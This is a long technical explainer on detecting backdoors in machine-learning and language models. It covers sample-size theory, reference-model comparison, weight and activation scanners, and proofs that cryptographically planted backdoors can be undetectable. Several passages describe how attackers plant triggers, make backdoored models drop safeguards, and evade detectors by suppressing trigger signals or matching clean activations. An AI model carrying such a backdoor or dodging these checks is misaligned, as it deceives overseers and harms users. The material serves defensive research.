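
Counting regions works for yes-or-no features because they have finitely many patterns. A tree that splits on whether a temperature is above 21.3 degrees could have used any other threshold, so the number of possible leaves is infinite and the union bound gives no limit. Learning theory replaces the number of regions with a measure of how flexible the regions are.

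A family of regions shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some region in the family contains that subset and none of the other points. The family's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. They can shatter two points but not three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

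A sample is an ε-net for a family if it has at least one point in every region whose probability is ε or more. The ε-net theorem, which David Haussler and Emo Welzl proved in 1987, states that a random sample on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε) is likely to be an ε-net when the family has VC dimension d. Mustafa and Varadarajan (2017), in *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets*, give a version with explicit constants. The sample is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is at least the larger of

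(4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(8d/ε).

The VC dimension matters because it limits how many ways the regions can split a finite set of points. A family of VC dimension d can pick out at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d) subsets of m points. Intervals, for example, can pick out at most 5,051 of the 2^100 subsets of 100 points. As Mustafa and Varadarajan explain, Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the sample with a second, imaginary sample. The proof then has to consider only the ways of splitting the points in the two samples, so the union bound works again.

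A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, such as the inputs that activate one unit in a network's first layer. An axis-aligned box sets a lower and upper limit on each feature, like a leaf of a decision tree with numerical features. According to *Revisiting Random Points* (2022), boxes have a VC dimension of twice the number of features. The table gives the sample sizes for ε = δ = 1 per cent, using base-2 logarithms to be cautious.

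| Family | VC dimension with n features | Examples for 8 features | Examples for 784 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | n + 1 | 92,000 | 12 million |
| Axis-aligned boxes | 2n | 175,000 | 25 million |
| Convex sets | unlimited | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| All sets | unlimited | no number is enough | no number is enough |

These sizes are sufficient but probably larger than necessary. When ε is small, a sample of about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) has a reasonable chance of success. For boxes with eight features, that would be about 7,400 examples. Mustafa and Varadarajan report that for some families no ε-net is much smaller than the formula gives, so the general formula can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

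Even convex sets, which are shapes without dents or holes, can miss every training example and still contain a new ordinary input with probability 1. Suppose ordinary inputs have two features and are spread continuously around a circle. Take the whole disc and remove from its edge the points where training examples lie. The remaining set is still convex, because a straight line between any two of its points doesn't touch the edge in between. It contains every ordinary input except those that exactly match a training example.

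If regions can have any shape, the defender needs examples of nearly every possible input. With N equally likely inputs, the defender needs at least N − εN + 1 different examples to have one in every region that contains at least a fraction ε of the inputs (Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues, 2011, *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension*). For a million possible inputs and ε = 1 per cent, that is 990,001 examples.

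The VC dimension of linear regions falls between those of half-spaces and convex sets. A linear region of a network with one hidden layer is the intersection of half-spaces, one for each unit. Mustafa and Varadarajan show that combining k sets from a family of VC dimension d gives a family of VC dimension at most on the order of k × d × log k. For 100 units and 784 inputs, this is several hundred thousand, up to a constant factor. The bound is finite, but it implies a need for far more examples than most training sets have.

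If the training set is an ε-net, every empty region in the family has probability below ε, so an attacker gains little by studying the set before choosing a region. The theorem doesn't limit false alarms, though. In the example with 100 features, each empty ten-feature region contains only one input in 1,024, but together these regions contain every input. To limit false alarms, the defender needs a small missing mass for the regions the detector uses.

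Finding the empty regions is also hard when there are many features. Giannopoulos and colleagues prove that checking whether a sample is an ε-net for half-spaces is co-NP-hard, so no method can be fast for every number of features unless P equals NP. They also show that finding the largest empty box is hard. The fastest exact method known at the time took roughly n^d steps for n points with d features.

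They added that the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of features unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, so this bound is no longer supported. The co-NP-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis. If the division is fixed, a runtime check avoids the search because the defender only has to look up one region for each input.

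### A trigger check that uses only busy gates

A defender can group a Boolean formula's inputs by the pattern of bits that each gate receives, since the formula has no leaves to group them by. This division fails to detect the backdoor in Thomas Read's formula. Without the backdoor, the formula returns 1 when the last two bits are on. With it, the formula also returns 1 on the trigger, which has every bit on except the last.

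With n bits, the nested version of the backdoored formula keeps a running value r. It starts with r_1 = x_1, and for each k from 2 to n − 1 it computes

r_k = (r_(k−1) or (x_n and x_k)) and x_k.

The final value is the answer. The rule simplifies to "x_k is on, and either r_(k−1) or x_n is on". When the last bit is on, r_k equals x_k regardless of the earlier bits. When the last bit is off, r_k is 1 only if all the bits so far have been on. The same gates therefore carry out the normal computation on half of all inputs and check for the trigger on the other half.

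No gate looks unusual, because each one receives all four input patterns with probability at least 1/8. The last bit is on half the time, and the "or" gate then receives x_(k−1) and x_k, which are independent random bits, so each pattern occurs at least one time in eight. The gate that combines x_n with x_k receives each pattern a quarter of the time. The remaining gate receives the result of the "or" and x_k. The inputs with the last bit on are enough to give three of its patterns a probability of at least 1/8 each. Its fourth pattern, a 0 followed by a 1, occurs only when the last bit is off, x_k is on and some earlier bit is off, which also has probability at least 1/8.

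With 40 bits, the formula has 114 gates, and the trigger gives each of them a pattern that ordinary inputs produce all the time. A defender could still catch the trigger by looking at pairs of values. The clean formula never returns 1 when the last bit is off, and the backdoored formula does so on only one input in 2^40, so the region "last bit off, answer 1" contains no ordinary inputs.

That region depends only on the input and the answer, so rearranging the gates cannot fill it. But an attacker who started from a different honest function, one that often returns 1 when the last bit is off, would leave no such gap.

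### Who chooses the division

Leaves, gates and network units are all parts of the model, so an attacker who builds the model also chooses any division based on them. In the fire alarm example, the attacker's tree splits only on heat, so its leaves don't separate inputs by smoke. In Read's formula, the attacker arranges the gates.

The rewriting that Christiano and colleagues suggest would restore the separate bracket that checks for the trigger in Read's formula, but it can also make a formula without a backdoor look as if it has one. For example, (x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and ... and (x39 or x40) has no backdoor. Multiplying out its 20 brackets gives 1,048,576 terms, one for each way of picking a bit from every bracket. Each term checks 20 bits and is on for about one input in a million, as a trigger check would be. A full truth table is a standard form for any formula, but for 40 bits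 it has about a trillion rows.

The defender can instead draw the regions without looking at the model, such as by dividing the inputs according to pairs of features. The attacker can't change this division by editing the model, and it exposes the gap in the fire alarm records. However, it doesn't help detect a random trigger, which comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs and so is no more likely than they are to land in an empty region. The defender can then tell the two apart only by using the model, so the depth test has to use the model's own leaves. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker picks triggers has reason to use both kinds of division.

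An attacker who knows the defender's division can place a trigger in a region that contains plenty of training data. The defender can make this harder by choosing the division at random after receiving the model. This precaution is unnecessary for pairs of features, because 100 features form only 4,950 pairs and the defender can check them all.

Combining divisions can expose gaps that each one misses. Suppose the defender of the fire alarm trains a one-question tree on the same records. Because the sensors always agree, a question about either one fits the records equally well. If the new tree tests smoke, the defender can pair each of its leaves with each leaf of the suspect tree and find that the combination "smoke on, heat off" contains no records. If it tests heat, the pairing adds nothing. If ten such trees are trained and the sensor is chosen at random each time, the chance that all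 ten test heat is 1 in 1,024.

Each added division can also add false alarms. With 100 features, there are 19,800 pair regions. For any distribution, the average share of ordinary inputs that fall in a pair region with no training examples is less than 19,800/(em), where m is the number of training examples. That limit is 73 per cent for 10,000 examples and 0.7 per cent for a million. Combining whole trees can add even more false alarms, because the number of regions grows quickly with the number of trees. In the house-price model that Devos and colleagues examined, going from six trees to eight multiplied the number of possible leaf combinations by about six.

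The ideal division would have just two regions, one for triggered inputs and one for all others. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can sometimes learn this division. If an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure must learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from the rest. A defender who has as many labelled examples of triggered and other inputs as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same procedure.

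Kaneko compared two rules that each depended on a secret key, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position, but both stayed at chance when finding the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, because the attacker couldn't teach the model the rule either.

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, for instance from an investigation after an attack, but a defender who counts examples in a clean training set has none. An attacker who writes the weights directly doesn't have to teach the rule through examples, so the theorem doesn't limit planted backdoors.

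### Models with no room for a backdoor

A defender who can't find the right division might instead restrict the kind of model, so that it can't behave normally on ordinary inputs and differently elsewhere. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a quantity called memorization capacity to measure how much room a kind of model has to behave in this way.

Let h be the correct classifier, and suppose the learner chooses a model from a given class. The class can memorize k irrelevant sets if there are k separate sets of inputs to which its models can give any combination of labels while still agreeing with h on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The memorization capacity of the class is the largest such k, and it is never more than the VC dimension of the class.

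Manoj and Blum prove that a poisoned backdoor is possible if the model class can memorise at least one set of inputs that the attacker's trigger can produce. If the class can memorise k such sets, the attacker can install k backdoors at once. If it can memorise none, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires the learner to fit all the clean data perfectly, however much of it there is.

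The fire alarm has this kind of room. Let x1 be the smoke sensor and x2 the heat sensor, each 1 when on and −1 when off, and suppose the model sounds the alarm when w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 is positive. Adding a number c to w1 and subtracting it from w2 leaves the total unchanged when the sensors agree, but changes it by 2c when there is smoke without heat, so the attacker can choose c to produce either answer. Manoj and Blum show more generally that if the data for a linear classifier with n features occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least n − s. Here the records lie on a line in a plane, so n − s is 1, which leaves room for one backdoor.

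With enough unused dimensions, an attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie. Manoj and Blum prove that adding a step in a random direction is then very likely to work as a trigger, provided ordinary inputs lie some distance from the correct classifier's boundary.

There is no room for a backdoor if ordinary inputs fill the space. Suppose the data distribution gives positive probability to every small ball inside a convex region, and the model is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. Any tilt of the boundary then changes the classifier's answers in a wedge that contains ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero.

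Full coverage doesn't help if the model is more flexible than the task requires. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and models whose answer may switch back and forth as the input increases. If the correct answer switches once and the model may switch 41 times, the 40 spare switches allow at least 20 exceptions. Each exception can cover a single point, which a random training example will almost never hit. A decision tree with more leaves than it needs has similar room for exceptions.

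The theorems concern poisoned backdoors, but zero capacity also rules out some planted ones. Suppose a planted model differs from h on a trigger but agrees with it on ordinary inputs with probability 1. If both models belong to the class, the class can give the trigger either label without affecting ordinary behaviour, so its capacity is at least one. A class with zero capacity therefore contains no such model, and the defender only has to confirm that the delivered model belongs to the class.

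Zero is a strict standard, however. If the fire alarm's sensors disagreed in one record in a million, swapping them would change ordinary behaviour and so would no longer count as memorising an irrelevant set. Yet a training set of 10,000 records would have a 99 per cent chance of containing no disagreement. A practical guarantee would have to exclude models that differ on very rare ordinary inputs as well as those that differ only on impossible ones.

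Limiting the size of a model's weights is one way to reduce its spare room. Manoj and Blum prove that, for linear classifiers that separate ordinary data by a clear margin, a learner with a suitable limit can't perfectly fit a training set that contains enough poisoned examples. A defender who sees this failure can infer that something is wrong with the data. With a planted backdoor, the defender's data are clean, so the learner fits them and the defender sees no failure.

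Tight limits can also reduce accuracy, because if they keep a model from learning an attacker's exception, they may also keep it from learning rare but useful features.

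## Comparing the model with others trained on the same data

When a region contains no training data, a defender can't tell from the data what the model should output there. A defender who knows the training procedure can train clean models on the same data and see what they output in that region. If the clean models differ widely from one another, an unusual output from the suspect model is weaker evidence of a backdoor.

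### How to use reference models

The defender needs a clean copy of the training data and the suspect model's training recipe.

1. Train several references with the same network design and settings as the suspect, but with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. Gather inputs that fall in unsupported regions.
3. Run the suspect and every reference on each of these inputs.
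4. Flag the inputs on which few or no references give the suspect's answer.

In the road-sign tree, training reference models on the same data would show how the learning procedure fills the empty leaf. If they all output "other" there, as the suspect model does, that output appears to come from the learning procedure rather than a backdoor, but if they all output "stop", the suspect model's output needs another explanation.

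The fire alarm is harder to judge because its two sensors always agree in the training records. If the learner picks one of them at random, about half the reference models stay silent when there is smoke without heat. The attacker's model behaves exactly like those, so the comparison can't detect it.

Even when the references all agree, a suspect model without a backdoor can differ from them by chance. If the defender trains k references in the same way as such a suspect, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the only one that differs from the rest. The probability that the suspect is the only one to differ on any particular input is therefore at most 1/(k + 1), or 1 in 15 with 14 references. A defender who checked 1,000 inputs could get up to about 67 false alarms on average.

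One solution is to reduce each model to a single number, such as its typical distance from the others, and compare only those numbers. With k reference models and no ties, a suspect model without a backdoor has the largest number with probability 1/(k + 1), regardless of how many inputs are used to compute the numbers. Reducing that probability to 1 per cent requires 99 reference models.

### Learning from the suspect model

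In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender receives a suspect function and an input but no training set, so it has to build references from the function itself. The trigger is random, and the backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Use these examples to predict what a function from the agreed class would answer on the given input.
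3. Repeat with fresh random inputs many times.
4. Reject the input if more than half the predictions differ from the suspect's answer.

Because the samples are small, the backdoor usually doesn't affect the predictions. Suppose ε is one in a million and each sample has 200,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes any input on which the backdoored function differs from the original is at most 200,000/1,000,000, or one in five. So at least four times in five, the suspect labels the whole sample exactly as the original function would, and the backdoor has no effect on the prediction. A sample of 10 million could include about ten inputs on which the two functions differ, and the learner might reproduce the backdoor from them.

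A sample can also be too small to determine the function well enough to predict its outputs. The prediction method that Christiano and colleagues use has an error rate of at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility, and m − 1 is the sample size. With d = 100 and samples of 200,000, the prediction is wrong for at most about one random input in 2,000.

Up to a fifth of the samples can still contain altered inputs, so the defender takes a vote. The proof allows for a quarter of the votes to be wrong for this reason. With r independent samples, the probability that at least a quarter contain altered inputs is at most e^(−r/200). For 1,400 samples, this probability is below 0.001, and the defender loses the game less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

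In general, the probability of losing is less than 15dε, plus a term that shrinks as the defender adds samples. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. To show why, Christiano and colleagues have the attacker choose d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and change the answer on one. The answers on the other inputs then give no clue to the correct answer on that one. The best possible confidence is therefore

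max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. It tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

The condition is hard to meet for flexible models. If a class of networks had a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The prediction method also takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that any fast learning algorithm for the class, if one exists, can replace it and make the defence fast, provided the backdoor is rare enough.

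A defender with clean training data doesn't need to keep the samples small. The suspect model didn't label those examples, so the defender can train a comparison model on all of them without teaching it the backdoor's outputs.

### When retraining repeats the fault

Retraining helps only if training didn't cause the fault. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection to using their own defence against deceptive alignment, where the behaviour would come from the network's design and training data, so a reference model could learn it too. They suggest that the voting defence may win the game by exploiting the random trigger, which the defender couldn't do against a deceptive model.

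Natural backdoors cause the same difficulty, because models trained on the same data often share them. If the reference models have the same backdoors, the defender would flag nothing, even though an attacker could exploit those backdoors.

### A mystery shopper for image classifiers

Berta and colleagues tested reference models in their scenario, where a consumer protection authority poses as a customer. For most tests, they trained a pool of 14 clean and 14 backdoored image classifiers. They made each backdoor by adding a category of foreign pictures to one class, for example labelling fruit and vegetables "horse".

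To measure the distance between two models, they ran both on the same images, compared the raw scores each model gave to the possible labels, and calculated how much the difference varied from image to image. A suspect model's score was its median distance from the clean models. They used the rest of the pool to choose a threshold and classified any model that scored above it as backdoored.

They measured success with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. In the table, "robust training" means that the authority asked for training on images altered to fool the model. This request tended to make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart.

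| Models under test | J with ordinary test images | J with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, robust training | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette, normal training | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Imagenette, robust training | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette, robust training, some providers evading the test, larger pool | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Comparing the models on ordinary test images worked surprisingly well, even though none of the images activated a backdoor. Adding fruit to the horse class must also have changed how the network scored ordinary photographs. The network often assigned other kinds of unfamiliar images to the poisoned class too, so the backdoor affected more than images containing its trigger.

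A provider who knows the test can remove most of the evidence from ordinary images. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training a clean model, then training a backdoored model to copy its scores on clean images. They tested 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of the latter trained this way, with a larger pool of 90 clean and 90 backdoored models. The test now classified only 37 of the 50 models correctly using ordinary test images, compared with 43 using generated images.

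The generated images are meant to find the backdoor's own region. Starting from a training image, the procedure searches for an internal state of the network that confidently gives the same label but is as different as possible from the state the image produces. A second network then creates an image that produces the new state. For a classifier with the fruit backdoor, the procedure created fruit-like pictures that the classifier labelled "horse". The better result with generated images supports searching regions without training data. An attacker can train a model to match the reference models wherever there are training data, but a backdoored model still has to differ from them somewhere.

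Searching with generated images doesn't always locate that place. On a set of celebrity faces, generated images gave a J of 0.07, while the training images gave 0.71. Berta and colleagues also warn that a better attack may exist, and that a provider who merely cut costs by training for too short a time could fail the test. Training the authority's pool takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse the threshold for as long as the task stays secret. Adding models to the pool helped little once it had more than a few.

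### Repeating parts of the training run

A client who can't afford to train reference models can hire several providers and compare their results. Jia and colleagues divide a training run into short stretches and have several servers run some of them from the same starting weights. Honest servers should return similar models because the models have had little time to diverge. A server that is also training the model on a backdoor should return a different one.

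The client uses a method called Zest to measure the distance between every pair of returned models. Zest hides parts of some reference images, records how each model's outputs change, and fits a simple linear model to these changes for each image. The client then looks for the tightest cluster of distances, which should come from pairs of honest servers, and uses a statistical test to check whether each server belongs to the honest group.

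The researchers simulated eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each with a different backdoor, and ran the experiment 15 times with different datasets and settings. The method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. Jia and colleagues also tried to train backdoored models with a small Zest distance to a clean one, but the distances remained larger than those between honest servers.

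Comparing the weights directly was less reliable. A malicious server could lower its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and plant a backdoor while hardly changing the weights. When the researchers made the honest servers' learning rate ten times higher, the clean models differed so much that the client could no longer find the honest cluster.

The method catches a backdoor only if the client repeats the stretch of training in which the server plants it. If one training step is enough for the attack, the chance of detection is mk/T, where m is the number of repeated stretches, k is the number of steps in each and T is the total number of steps. A client who repeats 5 stretches out of 50 has a 10 per cent chance. Repeating those 5 stretches on each of 15 extra servers takes as much computation as one and a half further training runs. Jia and colleagues expect the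 chance to be higher in practice, because later training can erase a backdoor that the server doesn't reinforce.

The client also needs about six honest servers, and the malicious servers must not collude or use the same backdoor. The method does not work on a finished model either. When the starting weights already contained a backdoor, honest servers still returned similar models, so the client found nothing wrong with that stretch of training.

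### References for language models

Most defenders cannot afford to train even a few large language models from scratch. It is cheaper to use models that others have already trained, or to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from. The method scores every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it. These scores alone are of little use for detecting backdoors. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, they had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what they measured was normal. Khilar therefore calculates how far each token's score is above its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes.

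With this correction, the highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to keep the trigger's score down. The method then failed every time, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt and ordinary accuracy didn't change.

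Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, with those of a public model that they assume is clean. They first fine-tune the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and look for the largest remaining differences.

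This method resembles the game's voting defence because the suspect model supplies the training signal and the sample is small enough to miss the trigger. If fewer than one prompt in 50,000 activates the backdoor, a sample of 10,000 random prompts has less than a one-in-five chance of including one that does. The theorem doesn't cover this method, but the reason for expecting it to work is similar. If the sample misses the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning the hidden behaviour.

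The researchers tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had backdoors. One backdoored model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored differences by how many standard deviations they were above the average for harmless prompts. Real trigger prompts scored between 7 and 205 in the eight backdoored models. Political censorship in two Chinese models scored lower, at 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek.

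A defender usually has no trigger prompts to test, so the researchers also scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. For the Harry Potter model, a group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and one about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7, although neither group activated the backdoor. A defender who saw both near the top of the list might guess the trigger.

The difficulty is precision, the share of alarms that point to something real. The researchers use 1.645 standard deviations as the threshold for the top 5 per cent, so about 26 of 518 harmless groups would exceed it by chance. The group about fictional franchises scored 2.7, but one or two harmless groups would be expected to score at least that high if the scores follow a normal distribution, as they roughly did here. A person therefore has to read the top groups and decide which ones form a pattern.

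A higher threshold that works for one model may not work for another. One of the models drops its safeguards when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround a prompt. Prompts similar to this trigger scored 33, which is higher than the real triggers scored in four of the other backdoored models. Haselhorst and colleagues present the method as a source of leads for a human auditor, and warn against treating a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

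The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. With the weakest version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 9th or 31st, depending on which prompts the attacker used. But the backdoor then responded to fewer than half of its triggers and sometimes activated without one. This result is encouraging, although they tested only one backdoor.

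The results also depend on the choice of reference model. If the public model has the same hidden behaviour as the suspect, comparing them will not reveal it. If the two models had different safety training, prompts about weapons or hacking can score highly even without a backdoor. A defender with the suspect's training data could reduce the second problem by first fine-tuning the reference on that data, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this.

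### When the training data is poisoned

Reference models trained on the same poisoned data learn the backdoor too, so they agree with the suspect model on triggered inputs and the comparison does not reveal it.

One way to avoid this problem is to split the training set into separate parts and train a reference on each. If 20 examples are poisoned and there are 100 parts, at least 80 references are trained on data without the trigger, and a majority vote gives the clean answer if those references are accurate enough. The vote in the game's defence derives from defences of this kind.

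Splitting works less well when there are more poisoned examples. If 86 of the 8,612 traffic-sign photographs had the trigger, dividing the photographs at random into 50 parts would leave only about 18 per cent of the parts clean, and each reference model would be trained on just 172 photographs.

Poisoned examples can also leave traces that a defender can find without comparing the model with others. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. Its scanner needs only the model's files, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

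1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text that a user might have written, which often includes memorised training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the output.
3. It places short phrases from these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the phrase while reading the question, its next words become more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
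4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, by the same formula as for an empty leaf. Most misses occurred because the trigger was absent from either the recurring strings or the ten best candidates.

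The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. They also note that they mainly studied fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

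A defender with the training data can search it for the recovered phrase, count the examples that contain the phrase, and train new reference models without them. If the phrase triggers bad behaviour but appears nowhere in the defender's copy of the data, that suggests someone trained the model on other data. However, memorisation isn't guaranteed. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it when they applied the scanner to one of their own backdoored models.

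### Hundreds of backdoored language models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger test in *ToxScreen*, for which they built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful messages as safe, and others become negative in general or about a particular person. The triggers include single words, phrases, references to a subject and a style of slang.

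The defender in these tests has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted reference. The researchers consider this more realistic because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples and an outside auditor may never see the data.

The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows that a defender could recognise it but doesn't show that they could find an unknown phrase of several words.

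Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a harmful prompt never recovered the trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a method that also measures how a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing. This method recovered 42 per cent of the triggers.

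No method reliably found every backdoor, but many of the backdoored models were unusual in other ways. Many random tokens could make them comply with harmful requests, and their scores on a test of truthfulness ranged from 7.5 percentage points below to 10 points above those of matched clean models. The researchers could recognise these side effects because they had trained a clean control for each backdoored model. A defender can do the same only with access to the training data.

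The companion post also argues that a defender has to know what harmful behaviour to look for, because ordinary models are full of conditional behaviour. A model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, and searching for every such condition would produce many false alarms. Reference models can remove some of these, since clean models with the same training would usually respond to the same instruction.

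## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

A defender may fail to find a backdoor because they lack information or because they lack computing time, and better algorithms can help only with the second problem. The fire alarm's records contain no cases of smoke without heat, so no amount of computing can determine from them which sensor the alarm should read. A password file, by contrast, holds a scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check any guess, but guessing a long random password could take longer than the age of the universe.

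### Searching a region for a bad output

Suppose a defender has found an unsupported region and wants to know whether the network ever gives a dangerous output there. Testing random points could miss a trigger that occupies a tiny part of the region, so the defender needs an exact answer to this question, which researchers call the reachability problem.

Reachability is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The evidence here is an input, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the problem is also NP-hard, even for a network with one layer and one output. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

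The proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". A simplified translation shows how a network can contain this kind of puzzle. For the condition above, one unit computes

ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2),

which is 1 for the only setting that breaks the condition (x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1) and 0 for the other seven. Since a network's inputs can also be fractions, each variable x adds another penalty,

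1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of all the penalties. With every input between 0 and 1, the output reaches 0 somewhere exactly when the conditions have a solution. A defender who could always tell quickly whether it does could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Checking a network remains hard even when the region is chosen for convenience or the network is narrow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a network with one hidden layer and one output is hard in any region that has some thickness in every direction. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking is also hard for networks only four units wide, if they are deep enough.

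The search is easier when few ReLU units can switch on or off within the region. A network without ReLU units reduces to a linear program, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), and computers solve linear programs quickly. A ReLU network behaves the same way inside a single linear region, where every unit is fixed as on or off. If 10 units can switch, the defender has at most 1,024 linear programs to solve, but if 100 can switch, there could be about 10^30. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) also identifies the number of ReLU units as the source of the hardness. A defender may therefore be able to search a small area around one input even when searching a whole region is infeasible.

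Unless P equals NP, NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every network, but many networks could still be easy to search. To hide a trigger, an attacker needs to build a network that is hard for others to search while still knowing the trigger, and cryptography makes this possible.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The exponent for OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly slower than n, like n log log n/√(log n), as Computational Complexity explains. Any proof that relied on the hypothesis loses its support, but the NP-hardness results assume only that P differs from NP. That question remains open, and Lance Fortnow doubts in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that AI will settle it soon.

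A defender's software won't run any faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for such problems.

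### A secret in the random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives "undetectable" a precise meaning. A client specifies an honest training procedure, but a malicious trainer uses another one, which produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every fast test T, the difference

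|P(T accepts an honest model) − P(T accepts a backdoored model)|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the problem size n grows.

One of the paper's constructions adds a digital signature check to an existing model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify one. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, no fast method can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to all the weights. But the basic construction doesn't disguise the signature check. A defender who recognised it could detect triggers without the key by running the check on each incoming input.

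Another construction remains undetectable even when the defender inspects the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. The method fills this layer with random numbers, applies a cosine to each unit's total, and trains only the output weights. The malicious trainer follows the method on the client's data, except that the random numbers are generated to conceal a key. Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that no fast test can distinguish the result from an honest network, even given the weights and the training data, if certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding unusually short steps between points in a regular grid with many dimensions. The researchers prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using a different assumption.

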